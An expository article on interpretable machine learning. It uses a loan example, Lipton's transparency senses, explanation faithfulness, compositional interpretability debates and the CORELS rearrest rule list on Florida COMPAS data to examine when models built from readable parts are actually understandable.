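# Building interpretable models from decision trees, logic gates and Boolean rules

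## What it means to build a model from readable parts

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, such as past loan applications labeled with whether the applicant repaid. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, this function is a long chain of multiplications and additions over numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning to. Interpretable machine learning is research that tries to make fitted functions understandable to people. One approach is to build the model only from parts that a person can read, such as yes/no tests, logic gates or if-then rules. A learning algorithm selects these parts, called the model's primitives, and connects them.

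A person who has read every part of a model does not necessarily understand the model, even if each part is simple. Each step of a neural network, for example, is school arithmetic. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can inspect every weight of a network and compute its output for any input, and still be unable to explain how it solves its task.

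In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other engineers had already mapped all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong, and removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and a few removals stopped only one game. Calling a transistor in that last group the "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. Engineers understand the chip in terms of registers, adders and an instruction decoder, which are groups of transistors with known jobs. So a reader can fail to understand a model built from readable parts because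 it has too many parts or because their names are wrong.

### One loan decision, written four ways

A Boolean variable is either true or false. Suppose a lender records three such variables for each applicant. *H* is true if the applicant's income is at least $40,000, *M* if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and *G* if somebody has guaranteed the loan. The operation NOT (written ¬) reverses a value. AND (∧) gives true when both its inputs are true, OR (∨) when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *M* or ¬*M*.

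A decision tree arranges tests on the variables in a branching sequence. As Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, explains, each step typically compares one variable with a threshold, and many trees are small enough for people to execute by hand; ambulance crews memorise one, called START, to sort casualties in seconds. The lender's tree might look like this:

- Is income at least $40,000?
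  - Yes. Has the applicant missed a payment?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes. Is there a guarantor?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
  - No. Is there a guarantor?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: refuse.

It has four tests and five end points, or leaves. Each path to an "approve" leaf is an AND of literals, and joining the three such paths with OR gives the whole decision as a formula:

$$(H \land \lnot M) \lor (H \land M \land G) \lor (\lnot H \land G)$$

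A formula of this shape, an OR of terms each of which is an AND of literals, is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. No term here has more than three literals, which makes it a 3-DNF. It is also longer than it needs to be. Whenever *G* is true, one of the three terms is true whatever the income and payment record, so the same function is

$$(H \land \lnot M) \lor G$$

which is a 2-DNF. In words, it is a rule set: approve anyone with a guarantor; approve anyone with sufficient income and no missed payment; refuse everybody else. The two approval rules can stand in either order.

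In a rule list, by contrast, the rules are ordered, and the first one that applies decides the case. If there is a guarantor, approve; otherwise, if there is a missed payment, refuse; otherwise, if income is at least $40,000, approve; otherwise, refuse. Swapping the first two rules would change the decision from approval to refusal for an applicant with both a guarantor and a missed payment. The reader has to remember that each rule after the first applies only if no earlier rule did. For example, the third rule doesn't mean that this lender approves everyone with an income of at least $40,000, because it refuses applicants who have a missed payment and no guarantor.

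The decision can be written as a circuit of three gates: a NOT gate on *M*, an AND gate that combines the result with *H*, and an OR gate that combines that output with *G*. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) proves that any tree of size *S* can be converted to a circuit whose size is at most a constant times *S*.

Converting a circuit of logic gates into DNF or a decision tree can make it exponentially larger. For example, a chain of *n* − 1 XOR gates computes the function that is true when an odd number of *n* variables are true. In DNF, every term must include all *n* variables, because changing any one of them changes the answer. Each term then covers exactly one combination of values, so the DNF needs a term for each of the combinations that make the function true, which are half of all 2<sup>n</sup>. For ten variables, that means 9 gates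 or 512 terms, and a tree for the same function has 1,024 leaves. The size of a readable model depends heavily on which primitives its designer allows.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Researchers had long called trees and rules interpretable without saying what they meant by it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word covered several distinct ideas, and he divided a model's transparency into three kinds: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Each is easier to understand by comparing two trees, the lender's tree of 5 leaves and one of 5,000. Trees of the second size are easy to produce. The 2021 paper on circuits also includes a proof that, for any *m* examples of a yes/no function, some tree of at most 2*m* − 1 nodes fits them all. A tree with a separate leaf for each of 5,000 past applicants would have 4,999 tests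 and would simply have memorised the lender's records.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The small tree passes. For the large one the answer depends on what the person wants to simulate, and Lipton accordingly suggested two subtypes, one based on the total size of a model and one on the computation behind a single prediction. If the 5,000 leaves are evenly spread, no path is longer than 13 tests, and an applicant could trace her own refusal over a cup of coffee. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever treats a missed payment as a point in someone's favour has to search all of it. (A lopsided tree of the same size could have far longer paths and fail on both counts.)

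This is why Lipton wrote that neither "linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and added that a compact neural network might be more transparent than a deep tree. Later authors have mostly agreed. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The extreme case involves ReLU networks, which are neural networks whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of active units, such a network computes a linear function. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network is exactly equal to a tree with one path for each activation pattern and a linear model at each leaf. Finding and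 storing all the paths is hard, and the tree form does not guarantee that a person can read the model.

Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation separately. Lipton's example is a tree node that corresponds to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A tree of any size can meet this requirement if its inputs are things like income, but not if they are anonymous scores bought from a data broker. Even a part with a clear description can have a role that depends on the other parts of the model. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of age or immune deficiency.

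Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but for deep networks there is no advance guarantee that training will work on a new problem. Whether a tree offers this kind of transparency depends on how the lender grew it. At each step, the classic method, CART, picks the variable and threshold that best separate the classes. It measures how mixed a group is by $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of class *k*. A group of half repayers and half defaulters scores 0.5, and a group of one kind scores 0. The procedure is easy to follow, but it never revises an early choice, and as Bau notes, a smaller tree with higher accuracy may exist. Newer algorithms search for the optimal sparse tree instead. Guaranteeing that a tree is optimal is realistic with 5 leaves, but much less so with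 5,000.

Some later surveys define this third sense differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three senses, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The nesting holds if "algorithmic" refers to the route from input to output, which is how the 2020 survey uses it. It fails on Lipton's definition, because a person can simulate a five-leaf tree without knowing how it was produced.

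### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Transparency is a property of models, but a refused applicant usually receives only an explanation, which can be good in two separate ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more and make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also argue that anyone who calls a method "inherently interpretable" has to verify that claim. They give the example of attention, the weights with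 which some networks combine their inputs, which researchers treated as self-explanatory until later experiments cast doubt on this.

A printed five-leaf tree meets the challenge easily, because the explanation is the model. But printing the tree doesn't show whether its labels are true. Suppose the lender's software sets *G* to true whenever the guarantor box on the form is not empty, and some applicants write "none" in it. The printed steps still match the computed steps, but for those applicants "approved because she has a guarantor" is false. A variable's grounding is the match between its name and what switches it on. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which offers a formal theory of explanations composed of parts, warns more generally that labels based on a model's structure alone, without a check against what the components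 do, may not reflect their function.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal steps. They define explanatory faithfulness over a distribution of inputs by how closely the intermediate values $s_i$ that the explanation gives at each layer *i* match the model's own values $x_i$. They had neural networks in mind, but for a tree, the natural counterpart of a layer's values is the set of tests answered so far.

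The loan decision shows how the two differ. As an explanation of the five-leaf tree, the short formula $(H \land \lnot M) \lor G$ has perfect behavioural faithfulness, as checking all eight combinations of values confirms, but it doesn't follow the tree's steps. The tree tests income first for every applicant, even those who would be approved anyway because they have a guarantor. If the income field is blank, the formula still approves an applicant with a guarantor, whereas the tree can't get past its first test. Agreement on a stated set of inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs, and knowing the internal steps lets a person predict where the formula and the tree will differ.

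Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because reasonable tests can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a model approves an applicant with good income, no missed payments and a guarantor, and the explanation offered is the guarantor. One test accepts this explanation because the guarantor is a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the others are. Another test removes the guarantor and rejects the explanation because the applicant's income and payment record are also enough for approval.

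Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three published criteria conflict in this way. The explanations they study are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its importance. Infidelity is the average squared error when these numbers are used to predict how much the model's score changes as features change. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed. In their constructed model, all four features are present and the score is 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. Three candidate explanations of that output compare as follows.

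| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is the most faithful by one criterion. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations: a list of two features may mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. This ambiguity matters in American lending, where the law requires creditors to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value,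 a standard method of dividing an effect among features, assigns 2 to each half of the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would have helped the applicant most. A rule could state the pair as an AND. Their proof covers attributions and selected features, not rules or trees, but it must also be clear whether a rule offered as the reason for a decision is necessary, sufficient or both.

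### Three things called "interpretable by construction"

The phrase, and its cousins "inherently interpretable" and "interpretable by design", can refer to three quite different objects.

In the simplest case, the model in use is itself readable, as when the lender runs only the five-leaf tree. The short rule list for predicting rearrest and networks of learned logic gates are also examples. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use such models because they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. The claim holds for the steps of the computation, subject to the earlier reservations about size and names.

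The lender could instead run a neural network and fit a small, readable tree to its outputs. The tree is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. Rudin objects that a copy with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten, and that the person reading it cannot tell which. Her deeper objection applies even at much higher fidelity, because a copy can match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model computes them. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data, could have an accurate copy whose rule is "predict arrest if the person is black", even though the original model doesn't use race. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any approximation to fail somewhere, so they would rather grade faithfulness by task or by region of the input space than require complete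 faithfulness. That is a sensible standard for copies, provided the grades are reported.

The most ambitious claim about readable logic recovered from a trained network is that the network itself computes in the way the logic describes. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, aims for descriptions of this kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. High fidelity to the network's outputs cannot validate a description, because a model that only imitates those outputs can have it too. The evidence has to come from the network's intermediate values.

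Some systems combine readable rules with a neural network. The network may detect named concepts in a photograph, such as a red beak, and pass them to a short list of rules that picks the species. A person can check the rules line by line, but their inputs come from the network, whose workings nobody has interpreted.

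## The argument that an explanation is a composition of understood parts

Researchers who favour trees and rules often treat such a model as its own explanation. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a whole, it is enough to say what each part does and how the parts fit together.
2. In a decision tree or a set of rules, every part has a fixed meaning that people already understand, and the arrangement is in plain view.
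3. So anyone who reads the tree or the rules has the explanation, and nobody needs to write another one.

The idea that parts and their arrangement explain a whole is a version of compositionality, a principle that philosophers usually credit to the logician Gottlob Frege. In language, it means that the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and how they combine. The parts have to be the right ones, however, as the transistors of the MOS 6502 processor showed. The claim about fixed meanings has a separate problem of where the meanings come from and who checks them.

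### A diagram, its functions and its names

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a mathematical definition in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI). They work in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, but the definition can be explained with little more than a drawing.

The argument starts with a diagram of wires and boxes. Each wire stands for a variable, and each box stands for a process that turns its incoming variables into its outgoing ones. The lender's circuit, for example, has input wires for *H*, *M* and *G* and one box each for NOT, AND and OR. At this stage the diagram specifies only which boxes feed into which, not what each box computes.

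Next, a map assigns a set of possible values, here 0 and 1, to every wire and a function to every box. Joining two boxes has to correspond to applying one function after the other, so the functions in the boxes determine a function for the whole diagram. If the lender put the OR function in the AND box, the diagram's structure would stay the same but the decisions would change.

Finally, an interpretation connects the diagram and its functions to terms that Tull and colleagues call "human-friendly". It names wires and boxes ("missed a payment") and can also give meanings to particular values ("yes" for 1). A value's meaning depends on the wire that carries it, so 0.5 may be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. An interpretation can leave some wires and boxes unnamed. If it names all of them, the model is compositionally interpretable. Tull and colleagues don't define "human-friendly"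 and leave the researcher or user to judge which terms qualify.

One example is a model of how slippery the ground outside a house is. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, these two determine how wet the ground is, and wetness determines slipperiness. The season wire has four possible values, the sprinkler wire has 0 for "off" and 1 for "on", and the rain wire carries the rainfall in millimetres. Each box also has a name, such as "average rainfall" for the box from season to rain.

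### Why a tree qualifies and a neural network does not

A decision tree fits this scheme if each question box takes in the applicant's record and a Boolean that is true only if the case has reached that question. The box copies the record onto a "yes" wire and a "no" wire, and passes "true" along the wire that matches the answer. Each leaf outputs its value if it receives "true" and zero otherwise, and the diagram adds up these outputs.

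For an applicant with an income of $50,000, a missed payment and no guarantor, the income question sends "true" along its yes wire to the payment question. The payment question sends "true" along its yes wire to a guarantor question, which sends it along its no wire to a "refuse" leaf. The other four leaves receive "false" and add nothing to the sum, which is 0 if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The boxes in this diagram are the same questions as on the printed tree, so anyone who understands the questions knows what every box means.

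Linear models qualify too. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Each weight is a box, usually taken to mean the strength of association between its input and the output. This gives a weight less meaning than a tree's questions have, as Lipton's example of the vaccination weight that changes sign suggests. Tull and colleagues themselves remark that the components of a linear loan model have no meaningful relevance on their own.

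A neuron in a neural network consists of the same boxes as a linear model, plus one fixed function applied to the sum. Anyone can draw the diagram of a whole network, although it will usually be huge, and anyone who has the weights also knows the function in every box. The inputs and outputs usually have names, but the wires in between do not.

The tree and the network differ in their interpretation, not in their diagrams or functions. Tull and colleagues call an interpretation "extra data" and point out that the same kind of model can be interpretable in one situation and not in another. Trees tend to satisfy the premise about fixed meanings because people usually fit them to tables whose columns have known meanings, not because of anything in the trees themselves. Tull and colleagues doubt that researchers can supply the missing names for a network after training it. Nothing in particular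 makes a network form the concepts that people use, and dropout, a common training method that switches off units at random, tends to spread information over many units.

A fully named diagram supports some explanations that inputs and outputs alone do not. If no path leads from a wire to an output, that variable cannot affect the output. In most neural networks, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the diagram rules nothing out. One can also replace a box in the middle and see what changes. And one can sometimes prove an output by substitution. For an applicant with a guarantor, putting 1 in place of *G* turns the lender's formula into

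$$(H \land \lnot M) \lor 1 = 1$$

which shows that the guarantor is a sufficient reason for approval. Tull and colleagues call this a rewrite explanation. They illustrate it with toy examples and say that its practical use remains to be demonstrated.

All of these explain the model, but the world may work differently. In one example, a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £5,000 more and had two pets. That may accurately describe the bank's model, but buying pets would not make anyone more likely to repay.

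Every model has some diagram, so having one proves little. Duneau (2025) notes in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* that a model can be compositional without any practical benefit, because the rules for combining its parts may be the wrong kind. Barbiero, Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose a rival definition in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, under which a model is interpretable only relative to a particular reference user. This seems right at least for names, since "diastolic blood pressure over 150" is a readable label for a nurse but may not be for the patient.

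### Testing whether a name is true

As a safeguard, the definition by Tull and colleagues already requires the name of a box to match the name of the function inside it. Gauderis and colleagues make this requirement the centre of their theory. One can explain a part by its structure (its label and its place in the diagram) or by its behaviour (what its function does to inputs), and they require both explanations to be the same. A person who looks only at behaviour may describe two different mechanisms the same way, and one who looks only at structure may give different names to two parts that compute the same thing.

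Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, because "a mathematical function" is a true description of any part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction test. Someone who has only the explanation must be able to rebuild each part to within a chosen error ε:

$$d(f, f^*) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *f* is the function the part computes, *f*\* is the rebuilt version, and *d* is whatever measure of difference matters to the user.

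A two-part loan model illustrates both tests. The first part, *g*, is the lender's careless guarantor check, which outputs 1 if the guarantor box on the form contains any text and 0 otherwise. The second part, an OR gate, combines this output with *R*, a variable that is 1 if the applicant has sufficient income and no missed payment. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 60 leave the box empty, 30 name a guarantor and 10 write "none".

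| Label on *g* | Does it agree with what *g* does? | How often does the rebuilt part differ from *g*? |
|---|---|---|
| "The box contains text" | Yes | 0 of 100 |
| "Somebody has guaranteed the loan" | No | 10 of 100 |
| "A function of the box's contents" | Yes | Nobody could rebuild it |

The true label passes both tests. The false label fails both at a tolerance of 5%, because a programmer who believed it would write a part that outputs 0 for the ten applicants who wrote "none". The vague label passes the agreement test but fails the reconstruction test.

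The test needs to check each part because comparing only final decisions could miss the false label. Suppose six of those ten applicants have *R* = 1, so the model approves them anyway. A model rebuilt from the false label then gives a different decision in only 4 cases out of 100, which is within the 5% tolerance.

The choice of data matters just as much. If all 100 applications had come through a website that rejects the word "none", the part rebuilt from the false label would match *g* every time. Someone describing *g*'s behaviour from those applications might well have written "has a guarantor" too, and the two readings would then agree. Gauderis and colleagues accept that faithfulness depends on the data used to measure *d*. For causal claims, they suggest using data from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model or its inputs. Typing "none" into the form is a simple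 intervention that would expose the false label.

Several explanations may pass, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They bound an explanation's length by adding up the bits needed to describe the wiring, to describe each part's function, and to connect the parts to concepts the reader has. Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each number in the model and 16 for each box or wire.

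- Drawn as a single box with 256 weights, the classifier costs 2,096 bits.
- A version in which a shared middle stage feeds separate boxes for animal and colour costs 1,824 bits.
- Cutting the connection from the shared stage to the colour box, without changing what the model computes, reduces the cost to 1,744 bits.

The last diagram is also easier to explain, because a reader can ignore the animal side when asking about colour. However, the count covers only the wiring and the functions. A shorter diagram can have parts that are harder to name, and by their criterion it is an improvement only if the bits saved at least make up for the added difficulty of interpreting it. If the new diagram has to match only the final outputs of the old one, its parts may also correspond to nothing in the original.

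### Wentworth's objection

The sprinkler diagram that Tull and colleagues use as a model of clarity is a standard example in causal modelling, the field associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two years earlier, John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, had used the same kind of diagram to argue the opposite. He wrote that it looks interpretable largely because of its labels, which the mathematics ignores. The same code could model a person's sleep, with season affecting room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep quality, which then affects the next day's productivity. If random strings replaced the words "rain" and "sprinkler", the model would compute exactly what it did before, but a reader would find it much harder to understand.

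Wentworth considers the objection that this is unfair, since connecting labels to the world isn't a causal model's job. He agrees that it isn't, but he thinks this connection is exactly what interpretability is about. Researchers who study a neural network count finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else as a success. The equivalent task for a causal model is to remove the labels and work out from the rest what each variable represents. He sees no reason to think people are any better at this for causal models than for neural networks. He suggests the success of deep learning may be lucky, because nobody is tempted to think they know what a network's unlabelled units mean.

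He calls such labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language long popular in AI. Drew McDermott made the same complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), which attacked the habits of his fellow AI researchers. He used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names like UNDERSTAND, given to a piece of code in the hope that it would understand something. He suggested replacing these names with meaningless machine-generated ones to see whether the programmer still admired the program. A database entry recording that happiness is a STATE-OF-MIND looks like knowledge, but it looks much less like knowledge when STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

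Replacing the names with random strings removes the interpretation but leaves the diagram and its functions intact. Tull and colleagues could accept that, because they too regard the interpretation as something added to the model. The remaining disagreement is about how much a reader can learn from the diagram and functions, and how hard it is to get the names right.

That depends on how many names must be checked separately. The five-leaf tree has three, one for each input. Someone who knows what the lender's three columns record can work out the meaning of every question and path, because each is a short combination of those columns. The sprinkler model may be harder to check. If a learning algorithm fitted it without any measurements of wetness, the "wetness" variable would be a number computed from rain and sprinkler, which might not track the water on the ground. Experiments on networks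 that detect named concepts have found false labels of this kind. The units of a neural network are also combinations of named inputs, but they are usually far too long for a person to turn into a name. The objection is therefore weak against small trees over well-documented data, but strong against any model with learned internal variables, whatever its primitives are.

### How many parts, and who arranged them

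Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title of his post went too far. In a comment, Byrnes compared a neural network that needs *N* unlabelled parameters to solve a problem with a probabilistic program that needs *M*. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is obviously more interpretable. If *M* is a trillion and *N* a quadrillion, the program may still be more interpretable in some literal sense, but nobody can understand either. The probabilistic programs that people call interpretable have a handful of parameters. Byrnes expected that a program with general human-level intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data.

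Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, replied that a large model can still be interpretable. Tan gave the examples of the Unity game engine, which models physical scenes, Pixar's RenderMan, which models light and image formation, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Each is too complex for any one person to understand completely, yet Tan considered them all useful and far more interpretable than learned neural models. But people wrote these programs, and Tan granted that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, was then only at an early stage of being able to produce programs like them. Byrnes did not object to a small synthesised model of handwritten characters. He worried about a model of everything, from the usual colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated, and he saw no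 way to label all its parts in English automatically.

Another commenter argued that Wentworth had drawn the wrong distinction. A neural network would be interpretable if someone chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights by hand to make those meanings true. Likewise, textbook causal models are readable because a person built them. On this view, labels become doubtful when a model is learned, so a tree or causal model fitted by an algorithm loses part of its advantage.

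Structure can also be defended without relying on names. One reply to the post argued that almost any structure that limits how an AI system does its thinking is helpful, because it leaves less room for dangerous computations and less to inspect. A further comment said it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known algorithm for probabilistic inference over some enormous diagram of variables, even if the variables remained a mystery. People who use such an algorithm directly know from the start that their system works this way. However, the same commenter added that if the inference algorithm is left out of the comparison, a neural network and a diagram of variables are both circuits and limit computation in much the same way.

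If the names in the lender's tree were replaced with random strings, a reader could still tell from its structure that it approves some applicants without using the third column, whatever that column contains. This becomes useful to an auditor once she knows what the column records, which is normally the easiest thing to find out about an input.

Tull and colleagues consider a huge rule-based model just as interpretable as a small one if every part has a meaning, although the reader may need software to trace its decisions. This is true of single decisions. But somebody who has to approve a system before knowing which cases it will handle, like the auditor of the 5,000-leaf tree, needs to understand how it will behave on any input. Software that traces one path at a time can't give them that understanding, and for some Boolean functions even the explanation of a single decision has to be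 long.

A person may be able to follow a game engine yet get lost in a tree of 5,000 leaves, even though every test in the tree is simpler than almost anything in the engine. *Search versus design* (Alex Flint, 2020) offers an explanation based on how people make things. When engineers design something, they alternate between construction, in which they put pieces together and learn how these behave, and factorization, in which they rearrange the result into subsystems that each have a simple and accurate description. In search, they instead specify an objective and let a computer try candidates until one scores well. Trial and error works equally well on tangled programs, so search doesn't require factorization. Most possible programs are tangled, and a search that isn't looking for a comprehensible one will rarely find one.

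Flint defines a comprehensible artifact recursively. It has a simple and accurate description, its parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, and only a limited amount of "glue" connects the parts to the whole. A car meets this definition, since a driver can understand it without thinking about the engine, and a mechanic can understand the engine as a set of further parts. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs fails it because, although the network's overall description is simple (a picture goes in and a label comes out), nobody knows how to divide the inside into parts with descriptions of their own. The original argument lacks the limit on glue. It needs one because reading the parts and their arrangement explains a whole only if the reader never has to hold too much of the arrangement in mind at once.

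A learned decision tree consists of readable tests, but a search procedure puts them together. CART chooses tests one at a time, without looking for groups of tests that together perform a recognizable function. A tree with 5,000 leaves may therefore be easy to describe as a whole, and so may each of its 4,999 tests, but there is no simple description of how the tests work together. A tree with five leaves has so few tests that this doesn't matter.

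Flint makes a related criticism of Rudin, though he otherwise admires her case for simple models. He compares her models to screwdrivers, which people understand on sight. A 3D printer is hard to understand on sight but easy with a good manual, and he would like learning methods that produce both a model and an accurate manual for it. He also thinks mathematical simplicity is a poor guide to what people find easy, because many people reason comfortably about complicated social situations but struggle with the short definitions of abstract algebra. He would rather measure the length of a model's shortest description in terms of concepts that a particular person already has. Gauderis and colleagues include a similar quantity, the bits needed for interpretation, in their count, but neither he nor they measured it for any actual reader.

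## A short rule list for predicting rearrest

The lender's tree is invented, but *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) fitted a model of similar size to real court records from Broward County, Florida. Courts there used COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores of several thousand defendants with their later criminal records, and argued that the scores were biased against black people. Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that anyone could read would predict as well as COMPAS.

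Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced the following list, given here in paraphrase:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Daniel and Maria are two invented defendants. Daniel is a 20-year-old man with no prior offences. The first rule applies to him, so the list predicts rearrest. His age and sex are a sufficient reason for this prediction, because it would be the same whatever his record. Maria is 24 and has three prior offences. She is too old for the first two rules and one offence short of the third, so the list predicts no rearrest. Her age and record are a sufficient reason for this prediction, because it would be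 the same if she were a man. All three rules predict rearrest, so their order makes no difference, and the list is a 2-DNF if each age band and each range of offences counts as one variable.

### Accuracy on the Florida records

ProPublica's file covers 7,214 people, and 6,907 of them have complete records. A person counts as rearrested if they faced a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment, which 46% did. Angelino and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation. They split the records into ten parts and held out each part in turn, learning a list from the other nine (about 6,200 people) and testing it on the part held out. Seven of the ten lists were essentially the same as the one above. The other three had a fourth rule, which predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

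On average, the lists correctly predicted the outcome for 66.5% of the people in the test part, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across the ten tests. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no rearrest" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and AdaBoost, which adds up many weak models with different weights. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

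This comparison is weaker than it looks because the competing algorithms ran with default settings and received only 13 yes/no features, with age divided into five bands. The complicated models predicted no better from these coarse features, but they might have done better with exact ages and offence counts. COMPAS partly addresses this concern, because it uses more than 130 survey questions and still did no better.

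A long questionnaire also makes errors more likely. Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Barnett and colleagues mention Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Anyone can recalculate the rule list's prediction in a few seconds.

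### How CORELS searches, and what it proves

Angelino and colleagues first combined the 13 features into a pool of about 122 conditions, each consisting of one feature or an AND of two. CORELS then looks for the list *d* of conditions and predictions that minimises

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

Here ℓ(*d*) is the share of training cases that the list misclassifies, *K* is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is the penalty added for each rule. For the Florida lists, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the training cases, or at least 32 people.

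This pool allows about 25 billion lists of up to five rules, and a laptop would need nine hours to evaluate them all. For lists of up to ten rules, it would need 21 million years. CORELS avoids most of this work with a standard technique called branch and bound. It starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. For each partial list, it computes a floor, a value that *R* cannot fall below however the list is extended. If CORELS has already found a complete list whose *R* is no higher than the floor, it discards the partial list and all its extensions.

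The floor is easy to compute because the first rule that applies to a person decides the case, so later rules can't correct the opening rules' mistakes. The *R* of any extension is therefore at least the opening rules' error rate plus λ for each opening rule. Suppose the best complete list so far has *R* = 0.350, and a partial list of two rules has already misclassified 34.2% of the cases. Its floor is 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, so CORELS drops it. This also rules out about 1.7 million ways of extending the list with up to three of the remaining 120 conditions. If the two rules had misclassified only 33.7%, the floor would be 0.347, but any extension would add at least another 0.005, so CORELS still wouldn't need to extend the list.

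Several other bounds remove further lists:

- **Support.** A rule that correctly classifies less than a share λ of the cases can't be in an optimal list, because deleting it would save more than it cost.
- **Order.** Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order decide the same people and leave the same people for later rules. CORELS keeps only the more accurate order. Five conditions have 120 possible orders.
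- **Identical cases.** Suppose ten defendants have the same features and six of them are rearrested. Any model that uses only those features makes at least four mistakes on this group, so CORELS can add these unavoidable errors to the floor.

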